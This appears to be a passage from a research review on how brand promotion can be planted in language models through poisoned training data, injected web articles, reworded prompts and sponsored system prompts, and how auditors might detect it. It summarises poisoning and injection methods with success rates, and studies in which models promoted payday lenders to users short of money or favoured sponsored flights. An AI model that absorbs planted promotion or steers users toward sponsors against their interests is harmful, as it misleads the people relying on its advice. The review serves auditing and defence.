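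To find out what the comments would do to a model, the researchers followed the design of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 experiment in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted claims that one company was better than its rival. The 2024 team assumed direct access to the training data and used text laid out like a chat transcript, which a developer could easily filter out. The newer study reused three of the 2024 pairs, promoting Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the target brand, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They tried three formats: the chat transcript, a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and plain text without labels.

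They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on data in which poison made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the target brand or to the same answer with the two brand names swapped. A model with no preference would choose the target brand 50% of the time. They then fine-tuned every model on clean examples and tested it again. The table shows the results for the transcript format, averaged over the three pairs.

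| Parameters | Before fine-tuning: clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning: clean | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the highest dose of poison shifted the preference by about 19 points in models of every size. At the lowest dose, the shift grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. This may be because larger models were trained on more text, so the same percentage of poison meant more planted text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest model.

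Fine-tuning removed most of this effect, especially in larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2.6 points at the highest dose, but this could easily be noise, since each of the 60 held-out questions is worth about 1.7 points. The same model's shift after fine-tuning was slightly negative for the plain-text format, which looks most like a real comment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that web comments can change what a model learns in pre-training, but weak evidence that they can change a finished assistant's recommendations.

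Unrelated queries would not help detect this pattern. The experiment measured probabilities rather than written answers, and its results don't suggest that a poisoned model would mention Citroën in, for example, a recipe. Counting mentions would not help either, because an answer comparing Citroën with Renault will name both. The auditor would have to ask both the suspect model and a reference model many comparison questions and count how often each brand wins. If written answers shifted as much as the probabilities did, telling 71.5% from 52.5% would take about a hundred questions per model, and telling 54.0% from 51.3% would take more than 5,000.

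### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these models were very small by commercial standards, and the results conflict on how size changes the effect. AutoPoison worked better on larger OPT models. In Yan and colleagues' versions of Alpaca, planted hostility to Joe Biden grew slightly with size, from 33% of answers at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. But their planted line of code appeared less often at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and the preference for Citroën and the other promoted brands faded faster in larger models once fine-tuning began. Newer models may also be more resistant. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* found that Llama 2 resisted AutoPoison better than the original Llama of the same size, at least when no more than 5% of the data was poisoned. Extending any one of these trends to a current commercial model would be a guess.

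In the one direct test on a commercial model, Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5-turbo, and the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0.5% to 29%. The model's existing training didn't protect it. But as customers of the service, the researchers chose all the fine-tuning data, which is much easier than slipping a few examples into OpenAI's own training data. The test is therefore more relevant to a customised assistant that an invoicing firm's rival offers to the public than to whether someone could plant a promotion in ChatGPT itself.

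The amount of clean text about the subject also matters. Only seven examples in Alpaca's ordinary fine-tuning data mentioned Biden. When Yan and colleagues added about 520 neutral examples about him to a set with about 260 poisoned ones, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13%. A large assistant's training data probably includes many ordinary examples that mention McDonald's, so promoting a famous brand may be harder than these experiments suggest.

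These results may be more realistic for an obscure brand. An invented shop called Snake Emporium had the strongest effect of the names and links planted in the AutoPoison experiments. Yan and colleagues found it easier to change a model's attitude to OpenAI than to abortion, and suggest that this is because the pre-training data contained much less about OpenAI. In this respect, a new invoicing service that nobody has written about is more like Gibble than McDonald's.

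It is harder to judge how later training affects a planted preference. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers tested their models straight after the poisoned stage, but a commercial developer may train a model further before release. The study of web comments suggests that clean training afterwards can remove most of a planted preference. Relying on this is risky, because in the case of OpenAI's goblins the later training included the model's own answers and seems to have spread the habit. The Gibble student is a more extreme example of the same danger.

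The difference between promotion that spreads and promotion that stays on one topic is probably the most transferable result, because Chaudhari and colleagues found it in both Gemma and Qwen models. The percentages are much less transferable, so an auditor planning a panel for a commercial assistant should allow for a mention rate on unrelated questions well below 5.6%, even if the promotion is the kind that spreads.

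## Experiments that plant promotion in what the model reads

Promotion planted in training data has to survive filtering and later training before it can affect an answer, whereas text that a model reads while it answers takes effect at once, as the Apollo-9 articles did. Such text affects only the answers written with it. It can arrive in a retrieved web page, a prompt the user copied, or the operator's system prompt, and each route leaves a different pattern of mentions. In one experiment, a planted instruction to recommend a brand made some models drop that brand.

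### One sentence in a web article

Kriplani's study is directly relevant to unrelated queries because half of its altered articles mention a brand from a different subject. Kriplani took 1,000 informational web articles on twelve subjects, including finance, food and travel, and invented 60 brands, five for each subject. Kriplani then paired every article with two brands. One belonged to the article's own subject, and the other belonged to a different subject but had some plausible link to the article, such as a shared audience. For example, a travel article for people who work abroad might be paired with an invoicing service. Adding each brand separately gave 2,000 altered articles, each with a single mention.

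To write the altered sentences, GPT-4o-mini picked a place for the brand, rewrote the sentence there, and checked the result for anything that sounded like advertising. Eight people then judged 25 paragraphs altered this way and 25 that the same model had written in one step. They called the stepwise paragraphs promotional in 31% of judgments and the one-step paragraphs in 57%. The sample is small, but it suggests that many readers of such a web page would not notice the promotion.

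GPT-5-mini wrote 2,000 test questions without seeing the planted brands. Half were close to one article, and half were broader questions about one of the twelve subjects. For each question, a search program picked the ten best-matching passages from the collection, and a model used them to answer the question. Kriplani repeated this with five answering models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, and three small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

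The study's Brand Mention Rate is the share of all answers that name the planted brand. Conditional Propagation is the same share, counted only over questions for which the search found the planted passage. The highest values, 62.7% and 75.9% respectively, both come from GPT-5-mini answering questions close to an article that mentioned a brand from the article's own subject. The search found the passage for 82.2% of those questions, and 75.9% of 82.2% is about 62%, so the two figures are the same result measured over different sets of questions. The table gives GPT-5-mini's results in all four conditions.

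| Question | Brand's subject | Search found the passage | Conditional Propagation | Brand Mention Rate | Recommendation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the article | Same as the article's | 82.2% | 75.9% | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| Close to the article | Different | 76.1% | 71.3% | 56.4% | 33.5% |
| Broad | Same as the article's | 48.0% | 66.8% | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| Broad | Different | 45.3% | 62.6% | 29.5% | 17.5% |

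Moving the brand into an article on another subject lowered its rate by only about six points. This makes sense because the search matches the question to the passage, and a travel passage with one stray brand is still about travel. The other four models named off-subject brands less often than GPT-5-mini did, but even Llama named them in 40.3% of answers to close questions and 18.2% of answers to broad ones. When GPT-5-mini named an off-subject brand, it recommended the brand 59% of the time, compared with 72% for brands on the article's own subject. An auditor who counted only recommendations would therefore miss more of the evidence in answers where the brand looks out of place.

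The 56.4% mention rate is ten times the 5.6% at which the poisoned Gibble teacher advertised on unseen tasks, but the comparison overstates how often retrieval would produce a mention in practice. Kriplani wrote the close questions to fit the altered articles and searched a collection of only 1,000. A live search engine chooses from far more pages, and an auditor's questions would rarely match an altered one. Suppose each of a hundred unrelated questions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fetching an altered page. With a Conditional Propagation of 71.3%, the auditor would have only about a 7% chance of seeing the brand at all.

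If the brand does turn up, though, the auditor can try similar questions, which should fetch the same page and produce the brand again perhaps half the time. Answers to questions on other subjects should not mention it. There is no particular reason to expect promotion in a model's weights to cluster around a page like this.

Filters that look for instructions hidden in web pages won't help, because the planted sentences contain no instructions. Kriplani suggests that systems could require several independent sources before naming an unfamiliar brand, but does not test the idea. The insider in the Apollo-9 case published eleven articles in three days, so this requirement would fail if it counted one person's articles as independent sources.

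### An instruction that can backfire

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, tested pages that do contain an instruction to the model. The experiment gave each model 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. The target was a pair made by Edifier, a little-known brand with good specifications. Four of the documents were about these earbuds, and Paeng altered one of the four. Paeng then measured how often the model ranked the Edifier earbuds in its top two. There was no search step, so the altered document always reached the model.

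Paeng altered the document in three ways. The first version used persuasive wording, with an emotional story, claims to be up to date and a false claim to be number one. The second added only an instruction to recommend the product. The third combined the two and made the document about three times as long.

| Model | Unaltered documents | Persuasive wording | Instruction | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
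| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of recommending the earbuds by 23 percentage points, and lowered Sonnet's by 18 and Opus's by 46. Three newer GPT models also recommended the earbuds far more often, but Paeng tested those with a longer altered document, so the 23-point figure applies only to GPT-4o-mini. Of the instruction-only results, the one for Opus is the most reliable. Sonnet's drop, from 13 trials in 50 to 4 in 50, could be chance given how many comparisons Paeng made.

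Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of a brand outside the comparison, to estimate how a model would rank the brand if it ignored that document and used only the other three. Opus then put the Edifier earbuds in its top two in 28% of trials. With the same three clean documents, the rate was 8% when the altered document contained the instruction alone and zero in 50 trials when it was the combined version. So for Opus, the altered document seems to have reduced the benefit of the brand's clean ones. The evidence is much weaker for Sonnet, whose rate was 8% both with the document replaced and with the instruction in it, as expected if Sonnet had ignored the document.

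The damage did not spread to other brands. When Paeng put the combined version in a document about Apple's AirPods instead, Opus's recommendation rate for the AirPods fell from 76% to 42%, while the Edifier rate barely changed. With Samsung's earbuds as the target, Opus's drop was too small to distinguish from chance, and Sonnet's rate rose slightly.

Paeng attributes the effect to safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful or manipulative requests. That seems plausible, but the GPT models have had safety training too, and Haiku, which doesn't show the effect, has had much the same kind as the larger Claude models. All the evidence comes from one product category in one language.

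None of the Claude answers contained a refusal or a warning, so the user would see an ordinary list of earbuds with a different brand in the Edifier's place. Paeng also made Opus state whether each document contained an injection. Opus identified the altered document every time, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, yet the Edifier earbuds reached the top two in only 4% of trials. Asking the model whether it has treated a brand fairly is therefore a weak check.

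An injection can thus make a model name a brand less often, and a panel of unrelated queries can't detect that. If a clean model names the brand in 0.1% of its answers to unrelated questions, there is almost nothing to suppress, and each answer without the brand has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.001 in favour of suppression. On the earbud question, where the rate at which Opus named the brand fell from 54% to 8%, an answer without the brand has a ratio of 92/46, or 2. An auditor would need about 700 answers without the brand to unrelated questions to get as much evidence as from one such answer to the earbud question.

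But the ratio of 2 depends on knowing that the clean rate was 54%, which Paeng measured by running Opus on the unaltered documents. Another company's model would have been a poor substitute. GPT-4o-mini recommended the earbuds only 17% of the time from the same documents, and compared with that, a rate of 8% looks like a small difference between models. A good reference is even more important when a brand is missing than when it appears too often, because bad reviews or the end of production can also explain why a model leaves it out.

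It is also harder to tell who caused a shortage of mentions. Edifier's marketing department is the obvious suspect when a model mentions Edifier too often. A shortage might come from the same department's clumsy attempt at promotion, or from a rival that planted the instruction on purpose, which Paeng raises as a possible "reverse attack". The motive is credible, given how many companies Microsoft caught planting instructions to promote themselves, but Paeng did not test the attack on a live search system.

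The persuasive wording is more worrying for ordinary users, because it contained no instruction and raised the brand's rate in every model, including the two where the instruction lowered it, though the rises for GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be chance. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, found a similar effect in online shopping. They gave models one product that met every requirement and others that missed one, then added sales claims or a flattering brand story to one of the weaker products. Models as capable as Gemini 3 Pro often chose the promoted product, even though they could reason well enough to find the best one. Labelling the promotion doesn't necessarily prevent this. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases in which a clearly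 labelled advert raised the rate at which models chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

### Prompts that someone else wrote

Many people copy prompts from online libraries, accept a chatbot's suggested prompts or use a service that improves their wording. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) asked whether the supplier of a prompt could favour a brand without naming it in the prompt.

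The researchers replaced a few words in each prompt with synonyms. Because a single prompt could have thousands of versions (6,144 in one case), they calculated the probability that the model's very next words would name the target, rather than generating answers to every version. They kept the version with the highest probability. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, so they used six small open models. They then generated 1,000 answers to each chosen prompt and counted how many named the target in roughly the first fifty words.

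The best of thousands of attempted replacements raised the target's mention rate by 78.3 points, but the average rise for brands was between 0.43 and 2.05 points, depending on the model. That average excludes brands that the original prompt produced either almost never or most of the time. But a supplier who can test many prompts in advance would publish the ones that work. Changing two adjectives in a request for a games console, for example, raised the rate at which Llama 3 named Xbox in long answers by 55.9 points. When the researchers showed 845 people some of their most effective prompts and the resulting answers, the participants mostly rated them the same as the originals.

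Ordinary rewording had a larger average effect than the deliberate attack. Paraphrases of the same shopping request differed in how often they produced a given brand by 3.6 to 18.6 points on average across the six models. In an extreme case, Gemma never named Instant Pot in response to one request for a pressure cooker and always named it in response to another. Those two requests asked for somewhat different features, so part of the gap may be legitimate. But an auditor who words a question differently for the suspect and reference models could easily create a ten-point difference through wording alone.

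For the same reason, an auditor who hears that an assistant keeps recommending Xbox needs the user's exact prompt. Rewording the question removes the manipulation. Unrelated queries would not reveal the bias either, because it comes from the original prompt's wording, which they don't contain.

### Sponsors in the system prompt

An operator's instructions accompany every conversation on a service, so they can affect many more questions than a web page or a copied prompt can. Wu and colleagues showed that most models will favour an expensive sponsored flight when the system prompt suggests it. The travel blog View from the Wing objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that this shows only that models follow instructions, and that the more expensive flight is sometimes better. The first objection is true but limited. The experiment shows that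 operators could promote products this way, but it is no evidence that any do.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53% of 200. With a short user request to list the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. Only IBM's small Granite model still chose the sponsored flight more than 1% of the time, at 8%.

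The table may explain less of the improvement than the paper's title suggests. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, and a request with only that instruction and no table cut the open models' rate of recommending the sponsor to 2.4%. Most of the effect could come from giving the model a clear criterion. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser worked worst, leaving the rate at 20.1%. A clear criterion also helped in Paeng's experiment, where telling Opus to judge earbuds by a list of specifications recovered more of the lost recommendations than warning it about injections.

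The exception was a test in which the user was short of money and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. Ryan Liu, who worked on the original study, told Yashee in *As chatbots serve ads, what is the conflict between users and AI* that all but one of the models in that study had recommended the loans more than 60% of the time. The replication counted any answer containing a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against the loans would count too. The researchers put such errors below 2% after reading 30 answers. That is too few to rule out an error rate of 10%, though even then the promotion rate would be very high. They argue that the table request wouldn't help on this task, because someone in financial distress is in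 no position to compare offers, but they didn't test it.

In the most useful test for unrelated queries, the user asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve itself, but the system prompt told it to promote three study services. The open models named one of the services in 68% of answers on average, ranging from 1% for Granite to 100% for two versions of Google's Gemma. Study services have some connection with homework, so the query and the promotion weren't completely unrelated, but the models still promoted the services in answers that didn't need them.

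GPT-4o included an advert in only 4% of its answers to maths questions. At that rate, a hundred questions would produce at least three adverts about 77% of the time. But the same model promoted payday lenders every time, and when users asked to book a particular airline, it brought up a sponsored alternative in 79% of trials. An auditor who relied on the maths answers would greatly underestimate promotion in the cases that cost users money.

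Sponsored recommendations also depend on who the user is. The researchers varied the wealth of GPT-3.5-turbo's user and the booking site's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. A test account that presents its user as poor might therefore get the sponsored recommendation one time in ten on a service that gives it to rich users nine times in ten.

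The replication also shows that automated judges can be unreliable. Three models judged the same 1,000 answers and found sponsored recommendations in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. In an early version, the judge reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave a verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7%. An auditor who made that mistake would have concluded that a heavily sponsored assistant was nearly free of promotion. Searching answers for a brand's name is cruder but avoids both problems.

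### What the mentions would follow

If a brand keeps appearing in a model's answers, the questions and users it appears for may suggest how it got there. The table lists the pattern expected from each route.

| Where the promotion is | Who would see it | Which questions would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Anyone whose search fetches the page | Questions close to the page's subject, even if the brand has little to do with it |
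| A copied prompt | Anyone who uses that wording | Mainly the question in the prompt |
| A memory note | One user | Possibly any subject |
| A system prompt | Everyone on that service | Possibly any subject |

The row for web pages is based on Kriplani's results, and the row for copied prompts on those of Lin and colleagues. The maths experiment partly supports the row for system prompts, but none of these studies tested a sponsor completely unrelated to the question. The row for memory notes is an inference from how assistants use them.

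Suppose the freelancer sees the invoicing service mentioned in answers about soup, Lisbon and sonnets. A single web page is unlikely to have caused all three mentions. If a friend asks the same questions in the same AI product and never sees the brand, a memory note becomes the more likely explanation, whoever put it there. If the friend sees it too, they could ask the same underlying model through a different company's product. The first operator's system prompt would have no effect there, but promotion in the model's weights would remain.

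These patterns are easy to confuse. A publisher could put the same sentence in the footer of every page on a large site, so that searches on many subjects fetch it and the mentions look like an operator's work. An operator could tell the model to mention the invoicing service only when someone asks about getting paid, and the mentions would look as if they came from a well-placed web page. An auditor who controls what the model reads can tell the two sources apart by removing documents, but someone with only a chat window has to compare subjects, users and services.

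## How models recommend brands when no injection is known

Even models without injected promotion recommend some brands more often than others, and their answers to the same question vary between runs. An auditor has to know roughly how large both effects are before calling anything suspicious. Most of the measurements come from marketing, search or fairness researchers who weren't looking for planted promotion.

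### Popular brands and familiar names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, audited three commercial systems in Italian: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They collected phrases that Italians type into search engines when shopping for insurance, travel, sports goods, or fashion and beauty products, and kept only those that named no brand. A language model turned 80 of these into questions such as "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?" The researchers asked each system every question ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, then repeated this with each of three descriptions of the buyer added, which gave 19,200 answers. They analysed the 1,176 brands that at least one system had named five times or more, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched Google for its name.

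The systems named brands in the most popular fifth, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as they did for the average brand. That average includes only brands that appeared in several answers, so the gap between a famous brand and a typical small company is probably larger.

With search off, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in only 0.87 more answers per hundred. Each rate is an average over all 20 questions in a sector, so it can be low even for a brand that dominates one question. For example, a pet insurer that appeared in every answer about vet bills and in no others would have a rate of 5%.

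Turning on web search made almost no difference, changing the figure of 0.87 to 0.89, although search could have helped smaller brands by giving the model pages about companies it has little information about. This is a weak test for Gemini, which searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, but GPT-5.5 and Perplexity searched nearly every time and showed the same pattern.

One reason may be that the model's memory influences what it searches for. GPT-5.5 writes its first search before reading any web page. That search already included 45% of the most popular travel brands that the model went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. This makes it harder to tell where a name came from. For 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions, the brand's name was in at least one retrieved page, but a model that searches for a brand by name will find pages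 that contain it. Retrieval still seems to have some influence, since two answers to the same question shared more brands when their searches were more alike.

Describing the buyer in three sentences somewhat weakened the preference for popular brands. The difference in answers per hundred fell from 0.98 without a description to between 0.80 and 0.89 with one, although the smallest drop could be chance. An auditor who asks one-line questions may therefore see more of this preference than users who explain what they need.

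Popular brands may have better products or more informative websites. To rule this out, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five real product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real names, where 1 is best, and 3.65 under invented ones. With a little-known real brand, the page ranked 0.19 places higher than with the invented brand. A famous brand did no better than the little-known one, within the margin of error. The advantage of fame in the larger audit therefore probably arises before the model has a full page to read, when it has to generate brand names itself. Rewriting the page in styles that GEO guides recommend, without changing any facts, moved it by only 0.02 places.

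Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a far stronger preference when models had less information to distinguish the products. They listed ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. One carried a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But the real brand won less than 5% of the time against an invented brand with clearly better specifications. Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand needs a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time.

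That estimate averages over models whose results differ widely. At the smallest rating lead tested, the invented brand won 92% of contests judged by GPT-4o-mini but only 22% of those judged by Claude. An auditor who used GPT-4o-mini as the reference model for Claude could easily mistake Claude's stronger tendency to choose known brands for an injection.

Chu and Hou conclude that a brand's name mainly breaks ties. They calculate that it explains 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while the product's specifications explain 82.4%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications. Someone who asks an assistant which moisturiser to buy usually gives no specifications, so unless a search supplies some, the model is in much the same position as in the 670 tied trials. The large preference in those trials is therefore more relevant to everyday questions than readers might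 infer from the 1.2% figure.

### When one supplier takes a whole category

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, found much greater concentration in computer code. They asked seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, to write programs for 30 kinds of task, each served by at least five providers. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it almost always uses one. The median was 0.80. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs.

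That last figure is more likely to come from the amount of example code on the web that already uses Google than from anything Google planted, though the figure alone might raise that suspicion. DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor of Google's with no obvious reason to promote it, and across all seven models more than 78% of the speech-recognition programs used Google.

The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini replaced Dragonfly with Google's paid service, whereas GPT-3.5 only fixed the fault. Gemini may have been promoting its own company's product, since the user had not asked for a different tool. But DeepSeek's results show that another company's model can also strongly prefer Google's service, and such a model might make the same replacement.

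The dominant brand can also change with the language of the question. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, through internet connections in several countries and without a user account. The table shows results from two cities, with six answers per row.

| Connection | Language of the question | Local suppliers | Global suppliers |
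|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | English | Fiken in 1 answer | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken, Tripletex and Conta in all 6 | None |
| Tallinn | English | None | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6 |
| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva in 4, SimplBooks in 4, Xolo in 3 | At least one in all 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva in 6, SimplBooks in 5, Directo in 4 | At least one in 1 answer |

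Location had a separate effect. A question in Turkish from Berlin mostly produced German suppliers, described in Turkish. With only six answers, a supplier named in all of them could have a true mention rate as low as about 60%. Still, local suppliers were much more common in all four cities when the question was in the local language, which would be hard to explain by chance.

Language made no such difference for project-management software, where ClickUp and Asana led in every language and no local product appeared. Žatuchin suggests this is because accounting software has to follow national tax rules and project-management software does not, but with only two categories this is a guess. Žatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of brand visibility in AI answers, and declares this interest.

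*"Global is Good, Local is Bad?"* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) reported that models associated global brands with positive qualities and local brands with negative ones. ChatGPT's English answers about accounting software fit that pattern, but its Norwegian answers show the reverse. If an auditor tested a suspect assistant in Norwegian and a reference model in English, Fiken's rate could rise from one answer in six to all six without any injection.

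Working in several languages can also make the count wrong. Žatuchin first counted the Turkish supplier Kolay in four of the six answers to the Turkish question from Berlin, but all four matches were the ordinary word "kolay", which means "easy" in Turkish.

### Brand names where nobody needs one

When an auditor asks about soup, a preference for Google among speech-recognition services matters less than how often a clean model names a brand for no good reason. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "brand leakage" for cases where a model names or evokes a particular brand when generic knowledge would do.

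In their tests, four small open models named some brand in 72% to 79% of their answers, but these rates do not apply to unrelated queries. Most of the prompts asked for a brand or pointed strongly to one, for example by quoting its slogan or by saying "Name a brand of cola that is often sold in plastic bottles." Every model named brands least often in response to the least leading prompts, which described everyday scenes, such as a grandfather giving his old leather sports shoes to his grandson. Even that prompt is related to Adidas and Nike in the sense used here, because both sell sports shoes.

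Models can also evoke a brand without naming it. They mentioned a distinctive feature of the tested brand, such as Coca-Cola's curved bottle or Nike's swoosh, in 37% to 42% of answers. A text search for the brand name would miss answers that mentioned only the feature.

There is therefore still no measured rate to replace the invented clean rate of 0.1% in the earlier example. Measuring one for a real brand takes many answers. If a clean model gave about 3,000 answers to unrelated questions and never named the invoicing service, an auditor could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. Famous brands probably have higher rates than obscure ones, so a stray mention of Google should count as weaker evidence of injection than a stray mention of a small company.

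Studies of brand visibility are unlikely to fill this gap, because answers without brands are of little use to marketers. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) left real estate out of its brand analysis because only 53.6% of the answers named a brand. An auditor looking for injection would want to keep several of the real estate questions, which were about tax and investment and which the systems answered without recommending anyone.

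### Why the list changes and the rate doesn't

Assistants usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a web search can return different pages each time, so the same question can produce very different lists of brands. SparkToro, a marketing-research company, and Gumshoe, which tracks brands in AI answers, collected 2,961 runs of questions asking for recommendations and got the same list less than once in 100.

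Exact repetition is a strict test, so other researchers measure overlap, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five brands that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. Schulte and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode questions in German, chosen for the Swiss market, over about six weeks. The average overlap between one day's brands and the next day's was 0.45 to 0.59, depending on the topic. When they later repeated the questions up to ten times within a day, it was 0.33 to 0.48, so the variation doesn't require overnight changes to the web or the models. The two sets of answers were collected separately, so comparing them doesn't show whether answers are steadier from day to day than within a day.

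A brand's mention rate can be steady even when the full list of brands changes from answer to answer. Suppose an assistant names one invoicing service in 90% of its answers and fills four more places at random from 20 other services. There are 4,845 ways to choose those four, so only about one pair of answers in 6,000 will contain the same list. Yet in a hundred answers, the invoicing service will nearly always appear between 84 and 96 times. Changing any of the choices changes the list, but the service's mention rate depends only on how often it is included. Mention rates can therefore still be useful to an auditor who sees a different list every time.

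The order of a list also varies separately from its contents. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses within four days by putting 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and from the United States. Two answers to the same question from the same system and country put different items first 32% of the time. In about four out of ten of those cases, both items were on both lists but in a different order. One question about board games produced 105 different items in 50 answers from a single system.

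Some of the 200 questions asked for facts rather than products, yet the systems still differed sharply on at least one of them. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer, while Perplexity never listed it and gave the same three other sports every time. On 14 of the 200 questions, one system almost always put first an item that another never named. With Perplexity as the reference, ChatGPT named Kambala 100 percentage points more often, and more repetitions would not shrink that difference, even though secret promotion is unlikely to be the cause.

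Differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote produced steadier answers than questions from existing collections, which included real users' conversations. An auditor who writes all the questions may therefore underestimate how much a clean model's answers vary in normal use.

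### How many answers to collect

The number of times an auditor needs to repeat a question depends on what they want to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues report that Schulte's team recommended seven or eight runs for monitoring whether a brand appears. In their own data, eight runs almost always identified the item that a system most often put first, provided that it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the right item only about half the time, and even 25 runs did so only about 60% of the time.

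Seven or eight runs are too few for most purposes here. If an assistant names a brand in half of its answers to a question, an estimate from eight answers could easily be off by 35 percentage points. An injected model that names the brand in 2% of its answers to unrelated questions has about an 85% chance of not naming it in any of eight answers. Asking new questions would help more than repeating the same one, and statistical tests have to correct for any repetition.

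In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) shows how to put a margin of error on such figures, using the websites that systems cite rather than the brands they name. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, put 200 questions about running gear to OpenAI's SearchGPT. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%. To estimate how much these shares could vary by chance, he used the bootstrap, which meant drawing 200 answers at random from the 200 collected, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the shares. He did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval ran from about 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4% to 8% for Runner's World, so Tom's Guide may not have been ahead.

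The table compares the advice and results on sample size.

| What the auditor wants to know | How many answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a brand appears in answers to a question | 7 or 8 | Schulte and colleagues |
| Which item usually comes first, when one is far ahead | 8 are almost always enough | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
| Which item usually comes first, when two are nearly level | 25 are right about 60% of the time | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
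| A website's share of citations, with an interval 5 points wide | 40–50 for Gemini, about 100 for Perplexity, at least 150 for SearchGPT | Sielinski |

A narrow bootstrap interval can still be misleading if all the answers come from one day. On the first of nine days, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations for questions about bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. Its average over the nine days was 0.5%, so an auditor who tested only on the first day would have greatly overstated its usual share. The bootstrap resamples only the answers already collected, so an interval based on one day doesn't account for variation between days.

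Sielinski also warns against collecting answers until the interval looks narrow enough. For SearchGPT, the interval sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in, so stopping while it was narrow would overstate the precision. Fixing the number of answers in advance is safer.

### A brand in 90% of the answers

Suppose an assistant names the same invoicing service in 90% of its answers about invoicing software, and the auditor has enough answers to be sure of the figure. This is usually weaker evidence of injection than a stray mention of the service in a soup recipe, though it looks much more alarming.

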